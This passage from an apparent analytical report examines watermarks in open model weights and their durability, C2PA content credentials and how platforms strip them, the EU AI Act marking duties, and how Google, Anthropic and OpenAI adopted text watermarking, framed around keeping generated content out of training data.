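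Six other systems carried the open-source watermark, though their operators did not mention it. These operators may have simply kept the default software. In many more systems built on the same models, the researchers could not detect the watermark. Some operators may have destroyed it by resizing or compressing the pictures, and the researchers could test only for watermarks that have a public detector. They also counted before the EU's marking duty applied, so more of these systems may mark their output now.

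Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, both from 2022, were two of the five most downloaded models. A developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so a model released without a lasting watermark can keep producing unmarked images for years.

### Building the mark into the weights

In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) developed an image watermark for openly released models. Models like Stable Diffusion first create a compressed description of a picture, which a decoder then turns into pixels. The researchers trained the decoder a little further, until every picture it produced contained the same hidden string of 48 bits, so users had no separate marking step to skip. The detector recognised at least 90% of pictures cropped to a tenth of their area, with a false positive rate below one in a million.

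For text, the usual method is to teach the model to imitate its own watermarked output. The developer starts with a watermark in the sampling code. In the version that Gloaguen and colleagues tested, the key selects a quarter of the vocabulary for each new token, depending on the token before it, and the software multiplies the odds of those words by e², or about 7.4. If the favoured words together had a probability g, their new probability is

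g × e² / (g × e² + 1 − g)

The watermark raises a favoured word's probability from 25% to 71%, but from 1% to only 7%, so it rarely forces an unsuitable word. The developer then trains a copy of the model on ordinary text until the copy's probabilities match the altered ones. The copy favours the same words with any sampling software, and the developer keeps the key.

A newer method needs no retraining of the language model. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, alter only the final layer, which converts the model's internal description of the text so far, h, into a score for every possible next token:

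token scores = (U + ΔW)h

U is the original layer and ΔW is the watermark. Multiplying ΔW by h roughly amounts to choosing one of several secret word lists according to the meaning of the text so far, and raising the scores of the words on it. Passages with similar meanings lead to similar lists, which helps the mark survive rewording. To detect it, the developer compares how probable the text is with and without ΔW:

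score = average of log(probability with the mark / probability without it)

A word whose probability the watermark raises from 20% to 30% adds about 0.41 to the total, and one whose probability it lowers from 15% to 10% subtracts the same amount.

This detector suits data cleaning less well than SynthID-Text's, because it has to run the language model on every page. By rough calculation, checking the 1.6 billion usable pages of a Common Crawl snapshot would take a sixtieth of the computing needed to train a model of the same size on 32 trillion tokens. A large developer could use that much computing to look for its own mark, but would find it harder to justify doing the same for every open model on the web. Typical scores also vary between sources of unmarked text, so the developer has to set the threshold by testing and cannot calculate a false positive rate in advance.

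The developer must also never publish the unmarked weights, because anyone with both versions of the final layer could subtract one from the other and recover the watermark. Bakshi and colleagues have released marked versions of four popular open models, but people can already download the originals, so these releases are effectively demonstrations.

### How long marks in the weights last

People who download open models often compress them to fit on smaller computers, fine-tune them for particular tasks, or merge them, combining the weights of two or more models into one. Gloaguen and colleagues tested watermarks in a Llama model with 7 billion parameters against all of these changes. One watermark was the kind taught by training. Another, GaussMark, is random noise that the developer adds to some of the weights. The table gives recall on passages of 200 tokens at a false positive rate of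 5%.

| Change to the model | Taught by training | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Half the weights set to zero | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% |

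The researchers tested only 100 passages per entry, so small differences mean little, but the pattern is clear. Compression does almost no harm to the watermark because it is designed to preserve the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning on unmarked text trains the model to imitate that text's word choices, so the watermark fades along with other learned patterns, even if nobody intends to remove it.

The fine-tuning method also affects how well a watermark survives. LoRA, a popular method that needs less computing power, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of adjustments to them. After 2,500 steps of LoRA fine-tuning, recall for the trained watermark was still 99% when the training data was mathematics, but it fell to 52% when the data was web text. These figures come from news-like passages. The watermark was much weaker when a model fine-tuned on mathematics wrote about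 mathematics.

More recent experiments show the same weakness. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to produce watermarked text, then fine-tuned it on German or mathematics. At a 1% false positive rate, recall fell from about 98% to 15–25% on text in the fine-tuning domain and 28–40% on other text.

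#### Making them more durable

Scharff and colleagues tried to make the watermark survive merging, a common practice that has produced more than 40,000 models on Hugging Face. At each training step, they temporarily mixed the marked model with the unmarked original in random proportions, then adjusted the marked model so that the mixture would also produce watermarked text. With one common merging method, this raised recall after merging by an average of 25 percentage points compared with ordinary training.

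It also helped when someone merged two fine-tuned descendants of the same marked model. The merged model carried a stronger mark than either of them, recovering part of what fine-tuning had destroyed. The procedure took about six hours on eight graphics processors, a tiny fraction of the computing needed to train the model.

Longer training also helps a watermark survive fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues taught a watermark to GPT-2, a small older model, using either 40 million or 9 billion tokens. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, recall at a 1% false positive rate was 48% with the shorter training and 81% with the longer. It was 91% when the model had learned from watermarked probabilities from the start. Fine-tuning on general web text still badly weakened the watermark in every case, and the researchers do not know how far these gains extend to larger models.

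OpenStamp is the most durable of these text watermarks on some tests. Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned a marked Llama model to follow instructions, as developers do to turn a raw language model into an assistant. The detector then identified 100% of the model's news-like passages and 70% of its answers to instructions, compared with 95% and 9% for a watermark taught by ordinary training. The answers matter more for data cleaning because most people use chatbots by giving them instructions.

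Image watermarks have the same problem. *Stable Signature Is Unstable* (Hu et al., 2024) reported that further training could remove the Stable Signature watermark from the decoder while keeping the images' visual quality.

### Determined users

Some people will try to remove a watermark, whether or not the model is open. InfoQ reports that removal tools became popular within hours after the large companies introduced text watermarks in August 2026. Researchers have made watermarks more resistant to removal. When a language model reworded text marked by OpenStamp, the detector still recognised 91% of the passages from Llama and 79% of those from another model, compared with about 60% for a watermark taught by ordinary training.

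In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved that, under two assumptions, no watermark can withstand every attacker without a serious loss of quality. The first is that the attacker can judge whether an altered text or image is still good. The second is that the attacker can make small changes that often preserve quality and that, when repeated many times, can lead to a wide range of other good results. The attacker does not need the key or any knowledge of how the watermark works.

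The proof relies on the need for a detector to rarely flag human work, which means it can flag only a small share of all the good answers to a question. Someone who can move freely among good answers will therefore almost certainly arrive at an unmarked one. The assumptions are plausible for an essay or an illustration, but harder to satisfy where only a few answers are correct or where nobody can easily judge quality. Removal also still takes effort, which someone publishing thousands of pages would have to repeat for every page.

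Someone who wants unmarked text may not need to remove a watermark, since they can run an open model that doesn't add one. Scharff and colleagues note that open models are coming close to the best available, so that person may give up little quality.

### What unmarked output costs cleaners and the public

A developer cleaning a crawl can tolerate a few people who evade watermarks, but a popular model that never marks its output leaves far more generated text in the data. In the earlier example, 400 of 1,000 pages were generated, and detectors found 80% of marked pages and wrongly removed 1% of human ones. Suppose that open models wrote 30% of the generated pages, an invented figure.

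| Who marks | Generated share after cleaning |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 12% |
| Everyone except evaders, who publish 2% of generated pages | 13% |
| Closed models only | 23% |
| Closed models, and open models with marks in their weights | 16% |

The last row shows the result if half of the open models' pages come from fine-tuned versions, for which recall is only 30%. A watermark this weak would be poor evidence against any one writer, but detecting it still recovers most of the loss for someone cleaning data in bulk. Watermarks in the weights are therefore useful to developers who want clean data, even at their present durability.

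Publishers are more likely to evade watermarks when being marked hurts them. A marketer who wants to rank high in search results has little to lose if AI developers privately use watermarks to select training data. But if search engines begin to demote marked pages, the same marketer will look for a model that doesn't watermark its output or pay to have the watermark removed. Large amounts of spam could then go unmarked, and AI developers could no longer use watermarks to keep it out of their training data.

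Both kinds of gap harm the public. A single unmarked fake video can deceive many people, and its maker may be the sort of person who would work to avoid a watermark. Popular tools that never mark their output are also harmful because people may come to assume that a picture without a mark is genuine.

### Why would an open-weight developer mark?

A developer that releases its model weights doesn't serve or record most of the text people generate with them. It can't search its logs for that text the way a closed developer can, so a watermark in the weights could be its only precise way to recognise the text in a later crawl. In this respect, an open-weight developer that trains on the web has more to gain from watermarking than a closed one. But the watermark would identify only output from the developer's own models, and would miss much of the output from fine-tuned versions of them.

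The risk of distillation gives a company less reason to watermark a model's output if it has published the weights. Competitors already have the weights, which are more useful to them than the output, although the company might want to know whether they are respecting its licence.

Marking takes little extra computation, as the training times above show. The larger risk is commercial, because users can easily compare open models and may choose one without a watermark, even if the mark makes no noticeable difference to the text. The developer must also keep every unmarked version private, which is awkward for companies that publish both a raw model and an assistant made from it. A developer that wants others to benefit from the watermark also has to run a detection service for output that earns it nothing.

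Rijsbosch and colleagues name model collapse as a concern for companies that both train large image models and run services with them. Eight of the ten such companies they counted marked their images, which is consistent with that concern, but those companies also have reputations and, in some cases, social media platforms to protect. The researchers found an invisible watermark in only two of the eight. The others relied on metadata, which is easily lost and therefore a weak choice for a company that mainly wants to recognise its own images later.

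Business customers may give developers a better reason to watermark open models. EU law requires a company that builds an app on an open model to mark the app's output, and a model that already marks its output saves the company work. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the European Commission's guidelines let the company rely on the model developer's mark if the company can show that the mark works. A developer could therefore attract customers with a good watermark, but only those who must comply with the law.

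### What the EU asks of open-weight developers

The marking duty in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act falls on providers of AI systems, such as chatbots and image apps. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that it does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models. Open-source systems are not exempt from the duty. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company that retrains someone else's system and offers it under its own name becomes the provider of a new system. The marking duty therefore passes to whoever turns a model's weights into a product.

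According to Cooley's *EU AI Act*, the experts' December 2025 draft of the voluntary Code of Practice for this duty suggested that open-weight models should carry marks encoded in the weights during training. The final version of June 2026 dropped this suggestion. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) describes the model-level marking requirements as "softened".

The final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) only encourages model developers to provide watermarking, and defines "encouraged" as purely voluntary. It also describes "model watermarking" as a mark that the system adds while generating. A developer could follow that advice by supplying sampling code, which anyone who downloads the weights can leave out.

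Two other provisions make exceptions for open releases. Companies that sign the Code must normally forbid users to remove metadata marks, but for open-source models a note in the documentation is enough. They must also keep the keys used to sign metadata secret unless this is impossible, as it can be when the software runs on a user's own computer. A user could extract any key that came with the program, so the exception is realistic, but a signature made with such a key is weak proof of where a picture came from.

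Enforcement will be hard where many small companies build apps on the same few models. Of the 40 services outside Hugging Face that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested, only three had a provider based in the EU. Providers outside the EU are covered if people use their systems' output in the EU, though the Commission says incidental or unforeseeable use is not enough by itself. A person who runs an open model at home for private purposes has no duty to mark anything.

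## What does the adoption of C2PA show?

Anyone can read signed metadata, so if every image developer attached C2PA records, each could recognise its rivals' generated images in a web crawl as easily as its own. Companies have used the standard for several years and have publicly explained why they adopted it, so we can check whether clean training data was among their reasons.

### How a record works

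C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) gives the example of an imaginary company, Fabrikam, whose program Text2Image 3.5 generates a picture on 15 March 2026. The program attaches a record in four steps:

1. It writes a set of statements, called assertions. They give the time, the name of the program and a code for the type of source, here "trained algorithmic media", which means that a trained model made the whole picture.
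2. It calculates a hash of the file, which would almost certainly come out differently if anyone changed the picture. Adding the hash to the statements ties the record to that one file.
3. It lists the statements in a claim and signs the claim with a private key. A certificate identifies the signer.
4. It embeds the whole record in the file, or stores it separately.

Another program checks the picture by recalculating the hash, testing the signature and looking up who issued the certificate. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) distinguishes three results. A record is "valid" if nobody has tampered with it or the picture, and "trusted" if its signer also appears on C2PA's trust list. In the third case, the program finds no record. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* explains that the list names the authorities that issue certificates to products that have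 passed C2PA's conformance tests.

If someone then retouches the picture, an editing program that supports C2PA adds a second record pointing back to the first. When a person retouches it by hand, the new entry has the source type "human edits", even though a model generated the original, so a developer sorting images has to read the whole history. The record can also show which part of a photograph an AI tool changed and include the prompt, whereas a watermark usually reveals little more than which company's system was involved.

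A valid signature shows who made the statements and that nobody has altered them since, but the signer may have lied. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critical study of the standard, points out that the hash doesn't cover the whole file, so someone can change the excluded parts without failing the check. Viewers are even easier to fool, since anyone can paste the Content Credentials icon onto a picture that has no record, as *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns.

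### How the record gets lost

If a customer uploads the original file of the Fabrikam picture to a website and the site passes it on unchanged, the record survives. A screenshot doesn't include the record, and resizing the picture or converting it to another format can delete the record or leave one whose hash no longer matches. The Decoder found that a video from OpenAI's Sora kept its record when a user pressed Sora's download button, but lost it when the user chose "Save as" in the browser.

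Social media sites were removing metadata long before generative AI. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, tested popular sites in 2013 and 2016 and found that some removed copyright and other information from photographs. One reason is that platforms recompress nearly all uploads to save bandwidth. According to Make Influence, a marketing company, the think tank RAND argued in June 2026 that this makes it unrealistic to expect every step from camera to screen to preserve the record.

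C2PA recommends backing up the record with a watermark that points to a stored copy, or with a fingerprint, which is a number calculated from the picture that a program can look up in a database. Both can survive a screenshot, but someone has to maintain the database.

### Who signs

C2PA membership is a poor guide to how many companies sign their files. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* reports that C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates in early 2026. By 14 May, only 54 products from 31 companies had passed the conformance tests. That understates how many companies sign files, because the tests had begun less than a year earlier and had a queue, and companies can sign files without passing them.

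OpenAI began attaching C2PA records to images from DALL·E 3 in 2024, and later did the same for its newer image generator and for Sora. The Washington Post reported in October 2025, however, that the version of Sora for software developers attached no record. In May 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* that it had become a conforming signer, and that it had added Google's SynthID watermark to its images because the records are easily lost.

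Google's Gemini also signs its images. Anthropic attaches Content Credentials to supported files that Claude creates, such as PNG and JPEG images. It offers a free public checker, but only approved organisations can use its text watermark detector. Meta has a seat on C2PA's steering committee, but in March 2026 its Meta AI service did not seem to attach C2PA records. It used an older, unsigned IPTC metadata field that anyone can edit.

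Camera makers sign photographs to show that they are real. Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to do so, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Sony, Canon, Nikon and Fujifilm have since added signing to some models. Support for signing in major phones began with Samsung's Galaxy S25 in January 2025, according to ImgKey, an anonymous website. Nikon had to suspend signing in 2025 because of a security flaw, and C2PA stopped trusting the affected certificates.

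Apple built its own system, an optional mode on the iPhone 18 Pro in which the camera sensor signs the pixels as soon as it captures them (Apple, 2026). Apple objects that C2PA systems sign a photograph only after software has processed it, and that a viewer cannot tell if someone has compromised a later step. It also worries that records could identify photographers working in dangerous places.

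Adobe supports C2PA across its Creative Cloud software, including the video editor Premiere. Specialist news-editing programs do not, according to 小寺 (Kodera, 2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, a Japanese report on broadcasters' use of the standard. A broadcaster whose camera signs its footage can therefore lose the signature during editing. Websites can lose it too, although the hosting company Cloudflare lets site owners keep the C2PA records when it resizes their images, according to SoftwareSeni's *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality*.

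### What platforms keep and what they show

A platform can read a record and label the post without keeping the record in the file. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025) tested whether platforms did either. The newspaper generated a video with Sora, confirmed that it had a record, and posted it to eight platforms with their default settings. All eight removed the record. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was altered or synthetic, in a description they had to click to see. The test used only one video, but some of the platforms belong to Google, Meta and Microsoft, which are all members of C2PA's steering committee.

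Larger tests have measured whether platforms label AI content, not whether the record survives. That same month, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported that five platforms had labelled only 169 of its 516 posts of AI images and videos. It repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 new images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI. The table combines results from Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* with IPTC's analysis of which metadata each platform seemed to read.

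| Platform | AI content labelled | Metadata it seemed to read |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | C2PA, but not IPTC's field |
| Pinterest | 67% | IPTC's field and OpenAI's C2PA records, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About half | OpenAI's C2PA records, but not IPTC's field |
| TikTok | About a third | Not IPTC's field |
| Instagram | 14% | IPTC's field, but not C2PA |

Many of these failures occurred without anyone removing a mark. Google and OpenAI used different versions of C2PA, and Pinterest could read only the simpler one. LinkedIn recognised all the content from Google and OpenAI but none from Meta.

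Evidence from later in 2026 is more limited. Rubinlake's *Digital Provenance* mentions a study of nine major platforms in which only three accepted signed files automatically, while the rest removed or rejected the metadata. This second-hand summary suggests that records were still often lost when files were uploaded.

### Why companies adopted it

The idea of signing photographs is older than today's image generators. Gregory (2026) recalls in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that his human rights organisation, WITNESS, began building tools for trustworthy capture about fifteen years ago, after people dismissed real footage from Syria and elsewhere as fake. Sony still sells its signing service to photographers as a way to show that their work came from a camera.

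AI companies and platforms mostly cite benefits to the public. OpenAI wants people, journalists and platforms to know where media came from. Meta said in 2024 that its users appreciated transparency, and LinkedIn mentioned a trusted experience. According to The Washington Post, the industry also offered marking to regulators as a safeguard against deepfakes that might disrupt elections or cause unrest. Governments have their own reasons. The U.S. Department of Defense's *CSI Content Credentials* discusses protecting organisations from deepfakes, while Government Communications' *Content Credentials* describes a British trial as a way to maintain trust in official messages.

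Legal requirements and customers' needs also give developers reasons to mark content. Anthropic cites its legal obligations as well as transparency, and IPTC argues that only C2PA meets the signed-metadata terms of the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI says on a help page that marks help business customers meet their own transparency duties.

None of these statements mentions keeping generated content out of training data. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, which is for people who train models, recommends signing a dataset so that its users can detect poisoning, where an attacker adds or alters examples to make a model misbehave. A dataset full of generated images would still pass that check if nobody had changed it since it was signed.

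Google and Meta both train image models, yet platforms they own removed the C2PA record in The Washington Post's test. That is odd if the companies want generated images to stay recognisable on the web, even for reasons they don't advertise. One possible explanation is that a platform can read the record before removing it. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data and sometimes use it internally without showing it to users. He did not mention training, but a platform could privately note which uploads were generated and use this to clean its own training data. It would then have no reason to preserve the records for rivals crawling the site.

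### Using records to remove generated images

If an image still has its C2PA record, the record identifies the system that signed it, which is better evidence than a classifier's prediction. A person's own photograph could still be mistaken for a generated image, because it could carry Anthropic's record after Claude converts it to another format.

The problem is that few generated images still have a record when a crawler finds them. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 images, 400 of them generated. Half of the generated images started with a record, and 40% of those records survive. Both rates are invented, but the tests above make heavy losses plausible. The developer can then identify 80 generated images, and removing them lowers the generated share from 40% to 35%. That is no better than the private watermark in the earlier example, even though the developer can read every company's records.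 If all the records survived, the share would fall to 25%.

In this crawl, a missing record only slightly lowers the chance that an image was generated, from 40% for a random image to 35%. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that absence could count against a picture only if people signed everything, including human work. C2PA advises the public to treat files without valid records cautiously, but a developer who applied that rule to a crawl would discard nearly all of it. The World Privacy Forum notes that ordinary publishers' work may also seem less trustworthy just because it has no record.

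Dataset builders also have to read the record before they process the image, because converting a picture to pixels, shrinking it and saving a new copy normally drops the metadata. Some builders inspect metadata for other purposes. *REALIS* (2026), which presents a dataset for testing AI-image detectors, describes scanning the EXIF data of 13 million candidate images, the ordinary unsigned information that cameras store, to help remove stock photographs. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) describes a search for copyright notices in the metadata of web-scraped training images. *Imagen 3* (2024) reports that Google removed AI-generated images from the training data to keep the model from learning their flaws, but its description of the filtering does not mention C2PA.

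Surviving records might be more useful for training a classifier than for filtering images directly. They could supply labelled examples of output from a rival's new generator as soon as people begin posting it, and the classifier could then flag similar images that lack records. But a developer can also get such examples by using the generator itself, so the records may save little effort.

### Why web text mostly falls outside

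C2PA works best when content travels as a file. It supports PDFs and common office documents, but people usually copy text from a web page without taking any file along. Version 2.4 of the standard offers three ways to attach a record to text, which Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* puts into software:

- A web page can hold the record, or a link to it, in the part of its code that browsers don't display.
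- Computer code and similar structured text can hold a link or the record itself in a comment.
- Plain text can end with a run of invisible characters that encode the record.

Developers keep only the readable text of a web page, so they would lose a record stored in its code unless their crawler looked for it first. A record written in invisible characters can survive copying, but it sits at the end of the text, so someone who copies a paragraph from the middle leaves it behind. It also needs one invisible character for each byte, so a 5,000-byte record would add about as many characters as an 800-word article contains. Cleaning software that deletes invisible characters would remove the whole record.

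According to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the standard recommends the plain-text method only where nothing else is feasible. C2PA therefore offers little help with the prose that makes up most of a language model's training data.

### Permission to train

C2PA records have included statements about whether a work may be used for AI training, and these are easy to mistake for information about the work's origin. *DECORAIT* (2023) describes four early flags that let a creator allow or refuse data mining, AI training, generative AI training and the use of a work as input to a model. Statements from a separate group have since replaced these flags, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions*.

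These statements record what the owner permits. A photographer can forbid training on a real photograph and someone else can allow it on a generated one, so a developer who kept only permitted images could still collect plenty of generated content. C2PA also suggests that the owner of an AI model include a statement forbidding distillation.

### Selecting human-made images instead

A developer could also use records to select images that a camera has signed, rather than to exclude generated ones. A missing record would then do less harm, because the developer would lose a usable photograph but not let in a generated image. YouTube already does something similar for viewers. It can label footage "Captured with a camera" if the uploaded file has a suitable record, as PetaPixel's *YouTube's New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024) describes.

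A camera's signature alone isn't enough to rule out generated content, since someone can photograph a generated picture on a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* guards against this by checking whether the subject was three-dimensional. The developer would also have to check for later AI edits and keep up with changes to the trust list, since certificates can be suspended, as Nikon's were.

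Scale is a bigger obstacle. If one web photograph in a thousand kept its capture record, a crawl of a billion photographs would yield only a million with records, whereas Meituan's cleaned collection held 1.2 billion images. The selection would also favour photographs from people with recent, expensive cameras and leave out paintings, drawings and old photographs. Signed photographs would be more useful as a small, reliable set for checking a detector or for the last stage of training.

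No large developer is publicly known to select training data this way. The closest research, *Self-Supervised AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025), uses EXIF data from real photographs to train a detector to recognize camera images, but it doesn't produce a cleaner training set. Capture's *AI Watermark & Dataset* explains how users of its app can permit AI training on their files. This could supply traceable images, though there is no sign that AI developers are buying them.

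Licensing may be the most practical route. A developer that buys photographs directly from an agency could ask for the original files with their capture records intact, so it would not matter if social media platforms removed those records from other copies. Writing has no equivalent of a camera sensor. A newspaper can add a signature to prove that it published an article, but the signature cannot show whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

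## Did self-interest or law bring text watermarks into use?

Companies that sign their images don't mention clean training data as a reason, but images are a poor test of that motive because public alarm about deepfakes is reason enough to mark them. Text is a better test because it is the main training material for language models, and until August 2026 no law in Europe or the United States required developers to mark it.

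A developer that badly wanted to keep its own output out of future crawls would start watermarking early, because nobody can watermark text that is already online. It would mark text in every country, since crawlers collect pages from all of them. It would especially want to mark text generated through its API, which lets other companies' software use the model, because anyone filling websites with thousands of pages probably uses it. A developer that marked text only to obey a law would start near the deadline and cover only the places and products that the law covers.

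### The watermark OpenAI held back

OpenAI could have marked ChatGPT's text years before it did. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a text watermark in 2022 and, according to Liu and colleagues, later told a workshop that OpenAI had not adopted it. In August 2024, The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*, reported that the company had spent roughly two years debating a text watermark that had been ready for about a year. One insider said releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button".

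OpenAI also surveyed people twice in April 2023, according to the newspaper's account, quoted by Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI. People around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. Among ChatGPT users, however, 69% believed the technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't. If those users had cut their use by a tenth, ChatGPT's total use would have fallen by about 3%. According to OODA Loop, a technology news site, employees wavered between the company's commitment to transparency and their wish to attract and keep users.

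OpenAI gave other reasons in *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), which it updated on the day the newspaper published its story. It described the watermark as highly accurate, even after local changes such as paraphrasing. But someone could defeat it by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between all the words and then deleting those characters. OpenAI also worried about stigmatising non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid, and about the total number of false positives in a very large volume of text.

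These are good reasons not to give teachers and employers a detector, but they matter much less for filtering a crawl. OpenAI could have switched the watermark on, kept the detector to itself, and removed its own text from later training data, the private use that Liu and colleagues recommend. It apparently decided not to, so either it expected little from the cleaner data or it feared being found out. That fear would have been reasonable, since The Wall Street Journal had seen internal documents and users who disliked the idea of an announced watermark were unlikely to welcome a secret one.

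### Google's early start

Google marked text before the law required it to. It added SynthID to Gemini's text in 2024, according to *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand* (Hamamoto, 2026). As of October 2025, Liu and colleagues knew of no other text watermark in wide use. By August 2026, Google was marking most of the text its systems generated, according to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine.

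Google's watermarking of Gemini text is the best evidence that a company will mark text without a legal duty, and Google had already tried to clean its translation data with watermarks in 2011. But the coverage only partly fits the purpose of keeping training data clean. Liu and colleagues mention the Gemini website and mobile apps, where people mostly ask for one answer at a time, but not the API. Google also had other possible motives. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, so Google could expect a legal duty to mark text, and it may also want to identify machine-written pages before ranking them in search. Google's published tests did not measure any benefit to later training.

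### What EU law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the AI Act has required providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as artificially generated or manipulated. Hamamoto points out that the Act doesn't prescribe watermarks. Its preamble lists them alongside metadata, cryptographic methods, logging and fingerprints. The chosen solution must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable only as far as is technically feasible.

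The Code of Practice, published on 10 June 2026, is more specific. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), signatories must in most cases use at least two methods, since no single one is reliable enough. They add signed, time-stamped metadata to any file format that supports it and embed an imperceptible watermark in the content. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so a company that signs the Code in practice promises to watermark its text. Text under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, is exempt.

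Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, but Article 50 applies to everyone who offers a generative system in the EU. Signing makes enforcement more predictable because, according to the European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code.

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and the European Commission (2026) listed 266 by 18 November. The number of companies that watermark text is smaller than these totals. Only 103 organisations had signed the section on marking, including Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council, and many of the rest had signed only the section for organisations that publish generated content. Still, the 103 include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

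A company that breaches Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, a large sum to weigh against losing some customers.

Before the duty took effect, lawmakers extended the deadline to 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before 2 August. The extension was part of the Digital Omnibus, an amendment meant to simplify the Act. Vaughan (2026), who writes about OpenAI's programming tool Codex, wrote that the later deadline applied to OpenAI.

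Laws outside the EU give developers less reason to watermark text. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require visible labels and entries in file metadata but only encourage watermarks. California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50, but its marking requirement covers only images, video and audio. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, nevertheless calls the two laws very similar and suggests that Anthropic's text watermark may serve both.

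### How the companies responded

Anthropic disclosed its text watermark in August through an update to its help pages. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg took this as a sign that the company was complying with a rule, not launching a feature, and Kiplinger's *Hidden Watermarks Will Track AI-Generated Text* also attributed the change to European regulation rather than market demand. In a longer explanation published on 14 August, Anthropic said it was watermarking Claude's text because it had to comply with the AI Act, and did not mention its own training data when giving this reason.

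The watermark's coverage is nevertheless close to what someone cleaning training data would want. Anthropic marks text from supported models in every country, whether it comes through Anthropic's own apps, its API or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Customers can't switch the watermark off. By early December, Anthropic had extended it to older models, as far back as Claude Opus 3. On some of these, the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control how the model picks words.

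Anthropic said it was marking text worldwide because it did not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region, and it promised to keep evaluating other approaches. The global coverage may therefore be a temporary side effect of a European law.

OpenAI moved more slowly. In June, it announced its support for the Code in *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026). There it listed marks for images only and hoped that provenance signals would help people detect disinformation campaigns and protect elections. It later said it was extending its marks to text, which it described as consistent with its commitments under the Code. Information Age expected both OpenAI and Anthropic to apply their measures worldwide.

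OpenAI announced the details of its watermark, textGrain, in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) on 5 October, 58 days before the extended deadline. Rijo reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026) that the detector recognised about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones, at a target false positive rate of 1%. Recall was much lower in mathematics, and editing also reduced it. Hamamoto cites press reports that replacing a tenth of the words with synonyms cut recall from about 92% to 66%.

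ChatGPT and Codex add the textGrain watermark only for eligible users in the EU. API customers anywhere can turn it on for certain models, but it is off by default. OpenAI said that starting in one region would give it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". Abu-Fadel (2026) noted in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that the company has not said whether the watermark will become the worldwide default.

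| Company | Start of text marking | Default coverage | Text generated through the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2024 | Gemini website and mobile apps (as of 2025) | No marking reported in 2025 |
| Anthropic | August 2026, with new models | Worldwide | Marked |
| OpenAI | Announced October 2026 | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU | Marked only if the customer chooses |

OpenAI makes watermarking optional for API customers. This follows the division of legal responsibility, since a business that builds an app on OpenAI's model usually has its own duty to mark the output. OpenAI says the option lets these customers decide how watermarking fits their transparency obligations. But the arrangement is poorly suited to cleaning training data, because customers who publish thousands of cheaply produced articles are among the least likely to mark them voluntarily.

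The regional limit makes the watermark almost useless for that purpose too. In the earlier example of 1,000 crawled pages, a developer that marked all 100 of its own pages could lower the generated share from 40% to 35%. If only 15% of those 100 pages come from users in the EU and carry the mark, the detector removes 12 generated pages instead of 80. With a 1% false positive rate, it also removes six human pages, and the generated share falls only to 39.5%.

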